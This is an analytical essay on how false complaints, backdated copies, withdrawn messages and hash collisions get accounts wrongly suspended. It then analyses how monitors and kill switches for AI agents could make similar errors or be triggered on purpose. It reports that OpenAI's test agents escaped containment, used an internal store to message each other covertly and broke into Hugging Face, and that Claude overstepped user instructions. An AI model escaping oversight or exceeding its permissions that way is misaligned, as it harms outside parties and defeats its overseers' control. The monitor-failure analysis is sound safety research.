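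The Yahoo Answers study is the best evidence that a large number of reports need not lead to a suspension. Yahoo suspended only about half of the 1% of users who attracted the most reports, and about 40% of the users it did suspend had never been reported. Yahoo was still more likely to suspend users who had been reported. It suspended 16% of users with at least one report, and the published figures imply that it suspended about 5% of those with none.

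A raw count of reports is unreliable partly because active users collect more reports simply by posting more. Kayes and colleagues therefore estimated how many upheld reports a user with a given number of posts would normally receive, and subtracted this from the actual number. Yahoo had suspended about 64% of the users in the top 1% by this score. Adjusting for activity makes an operator less likely to mistake heavy posting for abuse.

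But Yahoo employed people to check the reports, so its results can't show what happens on a platform that relies more on software. Even with human reviewers, the volume of reports could matter. Suppose reviewers correctly reject 99% of false reports, so that each one has a 1% chance of success. If attackers send 300 and the platform reviews each one separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The platform could then truthfully say that no fixed number of reports triggers a suspension, even though mass reporting caused this one.

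The calculation assumes that each review is a separate chance to make a mistake. If 300 people report the same photo, a platform can avoid repeated reviews by combining the reports into one case and reusing the decision. The Pakistani network encouraged members to report several parts of the same account, including the profile photo and cover photos, which would create separate cases. On average, 300 separate cases would produce three wrong decisions. If each wrong decision added a strike, the three strikes would be enough for Meta to limit some of the account's features.

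Heavy reporting could also lead a reviewer to an old post that did break a rule. The suspension would then be correct, but the user would have lost the account because they had enemies, while others with similar posts kept theirs. This may have happened to some of the Pakistani network's targets who used insulting fake names.

Weaker evidence suggests that the number of reports affects how many people see an account's posts. A marketing professional told AlgorithmWatch that a Facebook representative had confirmed this for accounts that attract frequent reports. One Instagram user found that her posts were missing from the app's "explore" page after someone reported her. The first claim is second-hand, and the second concerns one account, with no similar unreported account for comparison.

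Emma's case is more persuasive because Kayser-Bril knew she was a target before she lost her account. But a single well-chosen report might have been enough, so her case doesn't show whether she lost it because of the number of reports or because of what they accused her of. None of these investigations shows that Facebook or Instagram suspended accounts after a fixed number of reports. They also predate Meta's 2026 decision to give AI a larger role in bans and appeals, which could have made mass reporting either easier or harder.

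A controlled test of whether the number of reports affects suspension would need harmless accounts that are as alike as possible. Testers would randomly assign each account to receive one, ten or several hundred reports making the same accusation, then compare the suspension rates. Outsiders would probably break the platform's rules by doing this, but Meta could run the test on accounts it had created. The test should also vary whether the reports come from new or established accounts and whether they concern one post or many. If the suspension rate did not change with the number of reports, the victims' losses would need another explanation, such as fake twins or a reviewer misreading a single complaint.

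## Planted and forged evidence

Mass reports often make accusations that a careful reviewer can see are false. An attacker who plants evidence gives the reviewer something to find, such as a web page that looks like the original source of the target's article, so one complaint can be enough. If the planted item is a file that triggers scanning software, the attacker may not need to complain at all.

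Counting reports and weighting them by each reporter's record give little protection against a single convincing complaint. Weighting also can't be applied to automatic flags, because they have no reporter.

### How much convincing evidence proves

The odds calculation for abuse reports also applies to a piece of evidence. The ratio r is the chance of seeing the evidence if the target is guilty, divided by the chance of seeing it if the target is innocent.

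Suppose the evidence is an older copy of the target's post on another website, and that such a copy turns up for 90% of accounts that steal other people's writing and, by coincidence, for one innocent account in 100,000. Then r, the ratio of these two rates, is 90,000. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they become 90 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

Suppose forgers make such a copy for one innocent account in 1,000. The ratio falls to about 900, and the probability of guilt drops to 47%. If the account belongs to a well-known government critic, the chance of a forgery might be one in 20. The probability of guilt is then below 2%, although the copy looks the same.

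However convincing evidence looks, it can prove only as much as the rate of forgery allows. Forgery is more common when the target has determined enemies, so an operator that has learned from ordinary complaints how reliable such evidence is will trust it too much in those cases.

### The Tanzanian copyright complaints

Copyright complaints suit this kind of attack because US law encourages platforms to act on them quickly. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a platform from liability for what its users post if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. The sender must swear to be acting for the copyright owner, but the platform doesn't have to verify the claim. The act also requires platforms to have a policy for terminating repeat infringers, so enough false notices can get someone's account terminated.

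On 2 December 2021, Twitter announced that it had suspended 268 accounts that supported Tanzania's government and had used copyright complaints against activists. *The New Copyright Trolls* (Grossman, Giles and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network made its claims look valid. It copied text and images from tweets that criticised the ruling party, posted them on WordPress sites, and backdated the posts so they seemed older than the tweets. Fake accounts posing as Tanzanians or South Africans then reported the tweets to Twitter as infringements. According to Twitter, many of the accounts with African personas had previously used Russian ones, so someone in a Russian-speaking country may have done part of the work. This evidence does not show that the Tanzanian government ordered the operation.

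One target was Kigogo, an anonymous whistleblower with nearly 400,000 followers. The BBC's *Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'* reports that Twitter suspended Kigogo shortly before the election of 28 October 2020, citing more than 300 complaints. The attack came days after Kigogo tweeted about an alleged plan to tamper with ballots. Kigogo said someone had copied more than 1,000 tweets onto three websites. Twitter suspended the account twice, for 12 days in total.

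Kigogo was also heavily reported, with 300 complaints. Merging complaints into one case is a good defence against accusations made without evidence, but it might not have protected Kigogo, because a reviewer who checked a single complaint would still have found an apparently older copy of the tweet.

Contesting the complaints was also dangerous. A user who disputes a DMCA notice has to send a counter-notice with personal details, and Kigogo said Twitter would have passed an address and phone number to the complainant. Kigogo refused, suspecting that Tanzanian intelligence was behind the complaints. Menjivar explains in *Warning*, a post for the digital rights group Access Now, that a platform restores the material 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice if the complainant doesn't sue. With that delay, even a user willing to be identified could have missed most of an election campaign.

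The BBC says Twitter reinstated Kigogo and five other prominent accounts shortly after the journalist Maria Sarungi Tsehai wrote an open letter to its chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Grossman and colleagues attribute at least two suspensions to the network, so it may not have caused all six. The forgeries were also careless. The network had backdated its WordPress pages, but Twitter could have found hidden timestamps in their source code that showed this.

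### False copyright notices as a business tactic

Backdating is common outside politics too. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) describes a study by Shreya Tewari of Lumen, a public database of removal requests. She found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to misuse the DMCA with backdated copies. She inferred the misuse from the notices themselves, so some could be genuine. Her count also excludes any notice that never reached Lumen.

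Some forgers take over an existing site as well as changing dates. In a case described by Harvard Law School, someone took over a Colorado woman's abandoned LiveJournal blog and published backdated posts about a businessman with alleged ties to organised crime. The posts then became the basis for a complaint against a genuine investigative article about him. The blog's age would have reassured a reviewer who checked nothing else.

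The penalty can also extend well beyond the disputed article. Masson, a Canadian law student, described how a company copied several articles by cryptocurrency critic Mike Burgersburg and used the copies to support copyright complaints. The complaints led to the removal of Burgersburg's entire blog.

Many false notices contain no serious forgery. In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, accusing them of trying to remove rival T-shirt sellers from its search results. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), they used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. They claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and several sports teams, and in some notices they gave the company name as "TESTTT" or "this is funny game". Google suspected that their notices against another half a million addresses were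 also fraudulent.

These notices still worked. One retailer lost over $5 million in sales after the men targeted more than 35,000 of its pages between August and December 2022, including the start of the holiday season. Google estimated its own loss from this campaign at $2–3 million. Google had checked that the notices contained the elements the law requires, without confirming that their claims were true.

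The figures are Google's allegations, and nobody tested them at trial because the defendants never appeared. In September 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) and permanently barred the two men from sending Google false copyright claims. The injunction may do little to stop them, since they are in another country and were already using fake names.

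Google cites the volume of requests in its defence. It receives notices against more than 600 million web addresses a year, so the 117,000 that Google is satisfied were targeted by false notices are less than 0.02% of one year's total. Finding false notices is another search for rare violations, and many notices that look suspicious will be genuine. But wrongly doubting a genuine notice does less harm than wrongly suspending an account, because Google could ask the sender for more proof instead of rejecting the notice.

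*US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) describes how a sender calling itself DRF Corporation got Google to remove a Press Gazette article from its search results in June 2026. The article criticised a casino marketing company. DRF claimed the article was copied from a Reddit post, but the post was about a different subject, so reading both would have shown the claim was false. The article returned after a few days, and Google never notified the publisher.

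The same sender had filed more than 10,000 requests. Research cited by Courtney Radsch, who studies media and digital policy, suggests that Google has 100 reviewers for over a million requests a day. If they examined every request in an eight-hour shift, they would have less than three seconds for each. Google has said that the vast majority of its removals come from reporters with a record of valid requests. Relying on that record is a reasonable way to save time if new senders like DRF get a closer look.

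### The withdrawn messages in Bangladesh

On 21 and 22 May 2026, two months after Meta expanded its use of AI to enforce its rules, Facebook suspended the accounts of five Bangladeshi journalists and activists. All five said the suspensions came shortly after strangers sent them messages and then deleted the messages. *Send. Unsent. Suspended*, an investigation by the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab, examined their cases.

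Because the messages vanished, the targets had little evidence to use in an appeal. Zayan Ahmed Rony, an activist, read enough of one to see that it was sexual, and he didn't reply. Meta suspended him for "adult sexual solicitation". It gave the same reason in two other cases and cited "human exploitation" in a fourth, while the fifth person did not learn the reason. Rony briefly regained access to his account but lost it again, although he subscribed to Meta Verified, which promises better support.

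Dismislab has good evidence that the five people had very similar experiences. It collected images of their disabled profiles and found about a dozen online tutorials for a method that resembles what they described. It did not establish that the messages caused the suspensions, or that AI made the decisions. Meta did not answer its questions.

A stranger contacted the journalist Zyma Islam on 22 May, and Meta suspended her account soon afterwards. The same profile messaged her again on 30 June, and she lost the account a second time. She recovered it on 10 July. Meta was wrongly banning other people that year, so a single suspension could be a coincidence, but coincidence is a weaker explanation when the same sequence happens twice. Dismislab's cases can't show how often the method fails.

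The attackers' identity is less certain. On 25 May, Crack Platoon Bangladesh Cyberforce, a Facebook network that supports the Awami League, the party that lost power in Bangladesh's 2024 uprising, claimed responsibility for a broader three-day campaign. Dismislab could not verify the claim, and such a group has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Dismislab did find links between the network and accounts that had organised floods of bad reviews against news organisations. These links make the group a plausible suspect but don't prove that it was behind these five suspensions.

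The group has also boasted of using copyright complaints, according to Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026). In February 2026, Meta suspended a page with about 547,000 followers that documented human rights violations during the uprising. Its administrators contacted people named as complainants, who said they had never complained. Some of the videos may have infringed somebody's copyright, since the administrators don't claim to own everything they posted, but the complaints apparently didn't come from the real owners.

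Qadaruddin Shishir, one of the five people in Dismislab's investigation, edits a fact-checking site. Facebook had removed several of the site's reports after false copyright claims. An attacker who can choose between several kinds of evidence can look for the kind the platform checks least.

Meta says its AI systems catch twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and have cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. Even if both figures are right, they may be of little use in judging how Meta handles planted messages. If the stranger's message offered sex, the software would be correct to flag it, and the mistake would be blaming the recipient. Meta's policy on human exploitation lets it remove accounts for "interactions with other violating accounts", and if receiving a message counts as an interaction, a stranger can create the violation by sending one.

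### Harmless images that match a list of illegal ones

An attacker could also try to make hash matching flag someone who has no illegal file. Matching software has to recognise resized or compressed copies of a picture, so it accepts small differences. Researchers have used this tolerance to alter harmless pictures so that the software matches them to completely different ones.

*Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, 2020) showed that tiny changes to a picture could give it exactly the same hash as an unrelated one. When the researchers knew how the hash function worked, they could do this for nearly every pair of images and every type of hash they tried. Both worked at Facebook, which relies on hash matching.

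Struppek and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tested NeuralHash, which Apple designed to find child abuse images. They couldn't use illegal pictures, so they used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as the forbidden list. They then altered other images to match entries on the list and concluded that the attack was practical. They worried more that someone could alter a picture popular among a government's critics and let it spread, so that the software would flag everyone who saved it.

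In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues tested two widely used hash functions, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ. For each of 30 pairs of ordinary pictures, they tried to make one picture match the other. By the standard they had set, they succeeded with 17 pairs for PhotoDNA and all 30 for PDQ. They concluded that existing hash functions are probably not robust enough for proposals to scan encrypted messages.

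These were laboratory tests with harmless stand-ins, and there seems to be no documented case of someone losing an account to such an attack. An attacker would need a hash from the real list, which operators don't publish, and would have to get the altered picture into the target's account. Anyone who opened the picture would see that it was harmless, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends having a person check for false matches in this way.

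The check protects users only if it happens before the penalty. Because of a bug, Discord banned people over accidental matches, and it would have banned them over deliberate ones too.

The same report describes an attack on the hash database. Someone could alter an illegal image so that its hash matches that of a chosen harmless picture, then wait for the altered image to enter the database. The person approving the entry would see genuine abuse material and have no reason to object. The software would then flag copies of the harmless picture. A reviewer could still clear each user, but the false matches would continue until somebody removed the entry.

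Human review of an image helps far less when the image is real, as it may have been on the Meta accounts that hackers seized from Athenia Rodney.

### A forged key and a proper test

A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. Each certificate has a matching private key that only the site's owner should have. If the key leaks, a thief could impersonate the site, so industry rules require the authority to revoke the certificate within 24 hours. Revocation can make the site inaccessible to visitors, much like a domain hold.

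Hanno Böck, a German journalist and security researcher, tested whether certificate authorities check that a supposedly leaked key is real. In *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key* (2017), he described registering two domains and getting certificates for them from Symantec and Comodo. He then reported a forged key for each, along with several real leaked keys he had found online. Comodo noticed that something was wrong with the fake, but Symantec revoked the certificate.

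The forged key contained the certificate's correct public information, which anyone can copy, but its secret part was useless. The key would pass a check that compared only the public information. Böck tried this once with each company, so the test shows that Symantec's procedure could approve a key that didn't work, but not how often either company would make that mistake.

The certificate's owner would have struggled to find out why it had been revoked. Symantec didn't mention the fake key that Böck had posted online. Even after he had reported the fake under his own name, it kept telling him, as the owner, that his key was compromised. In a statement quoted by Lifehacker Australia, Symantec acknowledged a gap in how it matched keys, said it had corrected the procedure, and promised to review how it communicates with owners.

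The correct test is for the authority to sign a message with the reported key and check the signature against the certificate. A fake key will fail, however convincing it looks. In the comments below his post, Böck noted that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt already accepted revocation requests signed with the key itself. That signature proves the leak, so the authority doesn't need to trust the person reporting it or know who they are.

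### What can an operator check before it acts?

Few accusations can be tested with anything as reliable as a digital signature, but in each of these cases the operator could have checked something the accuser did not control.

| Accusation | What the attacker supplied | What the operator could check | What might still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tweet copies an older web page | A false date | Whether an independent archive holds the page from before the tweet | Archives miss many genuine pages |
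| A named person claims copyright | A borrowed name | Whether that person confirms the complaint through a contact found independently | The person may not own the work |
| A user solicited sex | A message, later withdrawn | Who wrote the message, and whether the target replied | The account may have been hijacked |
| A picture matches an illegal one | An altered picture | The picture itself | Review may come after the ban |
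| A private key has leaked | A fake key | Whether the key can produce a valid signature | Very little |

The check on messages looks like the easiest one for a social network to make. Meta runs the messaging service, so it should know who sent each message, provided it keeps a record of messages that senders later withdraw. Without that record, it can't verify the accusation either, and should be reluctant to suspend someone over it.

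Copyright is harder because the important facts often lie outside the platform. Twitter knew when Kigogo posted each tweet, but its own records didn't show whether somebody had published the same words earlier. The absence of an older copy in an archive would have been a reason for doubt but not proof of forgery. Twitter could still have asked the complainants for drafts or some other proof before suspending the account. It would still have been under legal pressure to remove the disputed tweets quickly, and with an election days away, losing even those tweets might have been enough for the attackers.

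## How systems that halt AI agents could make the same mistakes

An AI agent uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as running commands or changing records. Companies that run agents have started to monitor these actions and stop agents that seem to be doing harm. Most of their systems respond to automatic flags rather than complaints, so they resemble Google's image scanning more than a registrar's abuse inbox.

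### Who or what stops an agent today

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a July 2026 incident in which agents it was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. The most serious alerts page staff. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

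The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the agent to keep running. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, staff investigated an alert on 27 June and found agents misusing an internal software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. The break-in at Hugging Face followed two weeks later. Stopping the June test might not have prevented it, because the agents got out through a different vulnerability. But a pause would have given staff time to look more closely.

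People at OpenAI still decide whether to end a test, though the company is working on a way to end one automatically when nobody answers an alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI's end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

Some systems already halt AI agents automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks riskier actions before they run and can block them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can try another approach after a block, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system terminates it.

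The business software company ServiceNow has a kill switch for AI agents that keep starting work on the same records and running up charges. By default, it checks whether at least 25 records each set off the agent too often for three days in a row, with a limit of five times a day. According to ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), the switch only sends warnings unless the customer turns on enforcement, in which case it disables the trigger on the third day.

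Other switches need a person to press them. Okta, which manages logins for companies, requires an administrator to disable an agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent's existing access tokens keep working until they expire unless the administrator revokes them. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a switch that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

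The record of account suspensions gives some reason to expect that these systems will stop a lot of innocent work. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Harmful actions are rare among those that the system monitors.
2. Detectors lack the context to tell harmful actions from harmless ones.
3. One halt also stops the work that depends on the halted agent.
4. The operator that orders the halt doesn't bear its full cost.

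### How rare are harmful actions?

Real violations are common in some settings. OpenAI had told the agents in its hacking tests to exploit vulnerabilities, with some safeguards switched off, and they attacked outside systems for days. A monitor would have found many real violations in those tests. Operators can also raise the base rate of violations among checked actions by letting obviously safe actions through unchecked, as Claude Code does for reading files and for edits inside the user's project.

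Even so, most of the remaining actions in ordinary use are probably harmless. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. If one in 1,000 checked actions were dangerous, a million actions would produce 830 correct blocks and about 4,000 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the blocks would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, about one in 200 checked actions would have to be dangerous.

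Anthropic reached a false-alarm rate of 0.4% by having the model reason about each action that a faster filter had flagged. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions but missed only 6.6% of the dangerous ones. The extra step removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Both miss rates are rough estimates because they are based on only 52 dangerous cases.

### What the detector doesn't know

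Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its commands so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier has no record showing whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

Cruder detectors do much worse. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a keyword filter flagged 98–100% of harmless conversations with a finance assistant because ordinary finance requests mention the forbidden categories. Google's reviewers made a subtler version of this mistake when they recognised what a father's photo showed but not why he had taken it.

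An agent's operator should have an easier job than those reviewers, because it can record every instruction and action and write some rules precisely enough for software to check them exactly. In the same tests, a monitor built on such rules raised no alarms in 50 harmless conversations for each type of assistant, although with so few conversations the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent. However, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but also raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs.

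Exact rules also help little when the question is what somebody meant. If a user asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, it's debatable whether that permits overwriting the project's history. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the results of its commands to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped.

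### What stops along with the agent

The clearest example of a halt that spread involves a cloud account rather than an agent. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, ran part of its infrastructure on Google Cloud. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how an automated action by Google wrongly suspended Railway's account on 19 May 2026. Google restored access to the account 19 minutes after Railway's first alarm, but the outage lasted about eight hours because disks, servers and networking each had to recover separately. Software that Railway hosted on its own machines and on Amazon's cloud kept running, but customers couldn't reach it because the directory of routes to it was at Google.

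This version of events comes from Railway, and InfoQ (2026) noted that Google hadn't publicly explained the suspension. But Google restored the account quickly, which supports Railway's claim that the suspension was a mistake.

Stopping one agent should do much less damage than suspending an entire production account. MuleSoft says its switch can contain one rogue agent while the 12 healthy agents beside it keep working, but that is true only if the 12 don't need anything from the one that stopped. Railway had tested its network against the loss of several machines and still had a dependency that took everything down. Companies that link agents together will probably have similar weak points, and may also discover them only during an outage.

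Operators don't always choose the narrow option, either. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off the financial technology company Belo and its more than 60 accounts for 15 hours. *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Belo at first received only a vague message about breaking the usage policy, and that its employees relied on Claude's integrations and stored conversations for their daily work.

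Sometimes an operator can't cut off only the intended targets. In June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that it had to disable them for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). The shutdown wasn't caused by a false alarm, but like a domain hold, it cut off many people who weren't its target.

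### Who pays for a wrongful halt?

OpenAI has good reason to avoid false alarms, at least when it halts its own research, because it bears the consequences itself. That makes it an exception to the premise that operators don't. It says that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and that its stricter security has brought "great cost and delays".

OpenAI may even have too much reason to avoid pausing its own tests. It suffers nearly all the harm from a pause, but Hugging Face suffered much of the harm when the agents kept running. A company that considered only harm to itself would therefore pause too rarely. This is a good argument for a fixed rule like the 30-minute one, which gives staff less room to keep a valuable experiment running.

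The risk of losing a large customer's fees evidently didn't make Google check Railway's account before its software suspended it. Railway says it spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud, yet The Stack reports that it received no warning. The suspension also harmed Railway's customers, who had no influence over Google's decision. One told of an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, which took up that business's time and meant Railway lost a client.

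### One false alarm in a million actions

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents that each perform 1,000 monitored actions a day, for a total of 100 million. If the monitor raises one false alarm per million actions and every alarm halts an agent, the company wrongly halts 100 agents a day.

Each agent then has a 0.1% chance of a wrongful halt on any given day. If a task needs 20 agents and stops when any one of them does, the chance of an interruption is:

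1 − (1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 0.02

A monitor that correctly judges 999,999 of every million harmless actions interrupts the task on about 2% of days, or roughly seven days a year.

One in a million is also optimistic. Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4% is 4,000 times higher, and at that rate about 98% of the agents would face at least one false alarm on any given day. The comparison is a little unfair, since Claude Code checks only the riskier actions and Anthropic doesn't stop an agent over a single block. But it shows how much more accurate a monitor has to be if each alarm halts the agent.

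Human review would help here, as it does with account suspensions. If staff spent the full 30 minutes on each of the 100 false alarms, review would take 50 hours a day, which a company with 100,000 agents could afford. If the monitor raised ten times as many false alarms, review would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full shifts, and the company would be tempted to let the software decide.

The 2% figure also assumes that false alarms are independent. A faulty update could make the monitor treat a common command as dangerous and halt thousands of agents within an hour. Railway says the action that suspended its Google Cloud account affected many other accounts there. Spare agents protect a task against scattered false alarms, but not against this kind of fault if the same monitor watches the spares.

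### Where a halt is milder than a suspension

An operator can pause an agent and let it continue later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work for hours or days. It can pause a session and alert the user, who examines what happened and resumes the work if the alarm was false. Because a mistaken pause does little harm, the rule for doubtful flags requires much weaker evidence for it than for closing someone's account.

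Blocking a single action is even less disruptive. At a 0.4% error rate, Anthropic's classifier has about a 33% chance of wrongly blocking at least one action in a session with 100 checked actions. If each wrong block ended the session, about a third of such sessions would fail. Instead, the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The limit of 20 blocks could still cause trouble for very long tasks, because an agent that did nothing wrong would reach it after about 5,000 checked actions if the count never resets. Zoho may have run into the same problem with a fixed limit on complaints.

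Another mild response is to give the user a weaker model, so they get worse answers but can keep working. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated detection can mistake legitimate security work for an attack and send the request to the older GPT-5.2.

Logs also make mistakes easier to correct. An operator can often read an agent's commands within minutes, while the investigator in San Francisco needed search warrants to learn what Mark had done with his photos. An agent also has no reputation to lose, nobody calls the police about it, and its owner can start another copy.

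This last advantage disappears when the operator punishes the account behind the agent. Belo's employees were told that their company had broken the rules, which is an accusation against people. OpenAI can similarly act against customers who reach its models through their own software. A rule quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* lets it temporarily revoke access to that model when suspicious traffic exceeds set thresholds. If a business ran many agents on one account, that would stop all of them.

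### Where a halt is worse

A Facebook account can stay suspended for weeks without affecting anything else, but an agent may be halted in the middle of a task. If it has charged a customer and not yet placed the order, the customer is left without the money or the goods. MuleSoft offers a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which doesn't. An operator who suspects an agent of stealing money can hardly let it finish the transfer, so a halt is most likely to leave work half done when the suspicion is most serious.

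The vendor MuleSoft claims that its switch can return an agent to exactly the state it was in before the halt, so that a false positive causes only "a few seconds of downtime". But while the agent was stopped, someone may have cancelled an order or changed a price, and restoring the agent doesn't undo that. An operator who blocked every action based on old information would also block many harmless ones. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measures this kind of false alarm by comparing changes that make an agent's planned action wrong with changes that don't affect it.

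When agents share a credential, halting one of them can halt many others. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the internal software store that the agents misused. When OpenAI found in July that agents had taken control of the store, it took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. That response was justified because the attack was real, but revoking a shared credential after a false alarm would cut off every innocent agent that used it. Giving each agent its own credential avoids this problem and makes it easier to tell which agent did what.

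Agents also work fast, so they can do more harm while waiting for a person to step in. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to clear it. An agent that performs 1,000 actions a day would complete about 40 in that hour, and a faster one could complete thousands. An automatic halt would prevent those actions, but it would also remove the reviewer who catches most of the false alarms, and attackers could trigger it on purpose more easily. A temporary automatic pause followed by human review is a better compromise, as long as the pause wouldn't damage a task in progress.

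Restarting can also cause problems. When Railway came back, it sent so many stored requests at once that GitHub, the code-hosting site, began to limit them, which blocked logins and new builds. Thousands of agents resuming at the same moment could similarly overload the services they use.

### Few published error rates and fewer documented mistakes

Operators have published very little about how often their monitors are wrong, but researchers have tested some monitors of their own. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests one that predicts whether a task will fail by looking for agents stuck in loops. Predicting failure is different from detecting harm, but it involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. When set to raise no false alarms on a set of coding tasks, the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures.

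| Monitor | Harmless cases it flagged | Bad cases it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier (Anthropic) | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Rule-based monitor (*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*) | None, in 50 conversations per type of assistant | None in the test |
| Formal monitors cited in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* | 29.3% of runs | A minority of attacks |
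| Circling detector at its strictest (*Automata from Agent Traces*) | None | 88.7% of failures |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because a run contains many actions and so gives a monitor more chances to go wrong. Only Anthropic's false-alarm rate comes from a company's real traffic, which its own employees produced. OpenAI says the first version of its session monitor was "deliberately conservative" and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no rate for that monitor or for the alerts that page its staff.

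Documented wrongful halts of individual agents are even rarer. The public cases from 2026 mostly concern people who lost access to an AI service. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, vrbarros, a user of Google's Antigravity coding agent, reported losing access after a few hours and suspected a browser extension that tracked usage limits. A reply on Google's forum mentioned a "system-wide automated unban", which suggests that Google had wrongly suspended many others. Vaughan (2026), a developer, writes on his blog that safety checks blocked legitimate work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that an emergency rollback followed within four days.

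Belo's suspension was probably a false positive, because Belo got everything back within a day, but even this case isn't certain. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) treats the return of access as confirmation, but a company might also restore a customer to end bad publicity. Anthropic didn't publicly explain what its system had flagged.

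The small number of cases is weak evidence that wrongful halts are rare. Many of the known wrongful suspensions became public because the user went to a journalist, which an agent can't do. If a monitor stops an agent inside a company, perhaps only the person waiting for its work will notice. OpenAI could fill much of this gap in the evidence by publishing how many alerts page its staff, how many of those they clear within 30 minutes, and how many pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

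## Halting systems as denial-of-service weapons

Anyone who learns what makes a monitor halt harmless agents can trigger those halts on purpose. That would be a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable to its rightful users. The best-known kind overloads a server with traffic, but here the attacker only has to set off the operator's own protection.

A protective stop works as a weapon when outsiders can trigger it, when the harm to the target far exceeds the effort of triggering it, and when the target recovers slowly. A fire alarm makes a poor weapon because recovery is quick. Any visitor can easily empty an office building by pulling the handle, but everyone is back at work within half an hour, so few people bother. If each false alarm closed the building for a week, the tenants' competitors might be much more tempted to pull the handle.

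### Locked out by a stranger's wrong passwords

Login systems had this problem long before AI agents existed. To stop people from guessing passwords, many systems lock an account after a few failed attempts. Someone who knows only a username can therefore lock out the account's owner by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. A bidder in an online auction could use this to keep a rival from logging in during the last few minutes.

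If five wrong passwords lock an account for 30 minutes, an attacker can keep the owner out almost permanently with five attempts every half hour, or 240 a day. Doing this to 1,000 people takes about three attempts per second, which one ordinary computer can easily manage.

The lock still allows 240 guesses a day. It protects the account by limiting guesses, and shutting out the owner adds no protection. A system could apply the same limit only to unfamiliar devices, which would give the attacker no more guesses and let the owner keep logging in from a phone that has used the account for years. An owner with a new phone could still have trouble logging in during an attack, but most owners wouldn't notice the attack.

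Similarly, an operator that halts AI agents can restrict the source of the alarms, such as a web page or a group of reporters, or stop the agent they are about. Stopping the agent is the right response if it is doing harm, but it is also what an attacker wants.

### Estimating the downtime

A simple estimate shows how much an attacker can achieve:

downtime per day = triggers per day × chance that each causes a halt × hours to recover

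If a system receives one trigger a day, and each trigger has a 20% chance of halting it for six hours, it is down for an average of 1.2 hours a day, or 5% of the time. If the chance is 2% and recovery takes one hour, the average is 72 seconds a day, or less than 0.1% of the time. The lower chance of a halt reduces downtime by a factor of ten and the faster recovery by a factor of six, for a combined factor of 60. An operator that can't improve its detector can therefore still reduce downtime substantially by answering appeals sooner.

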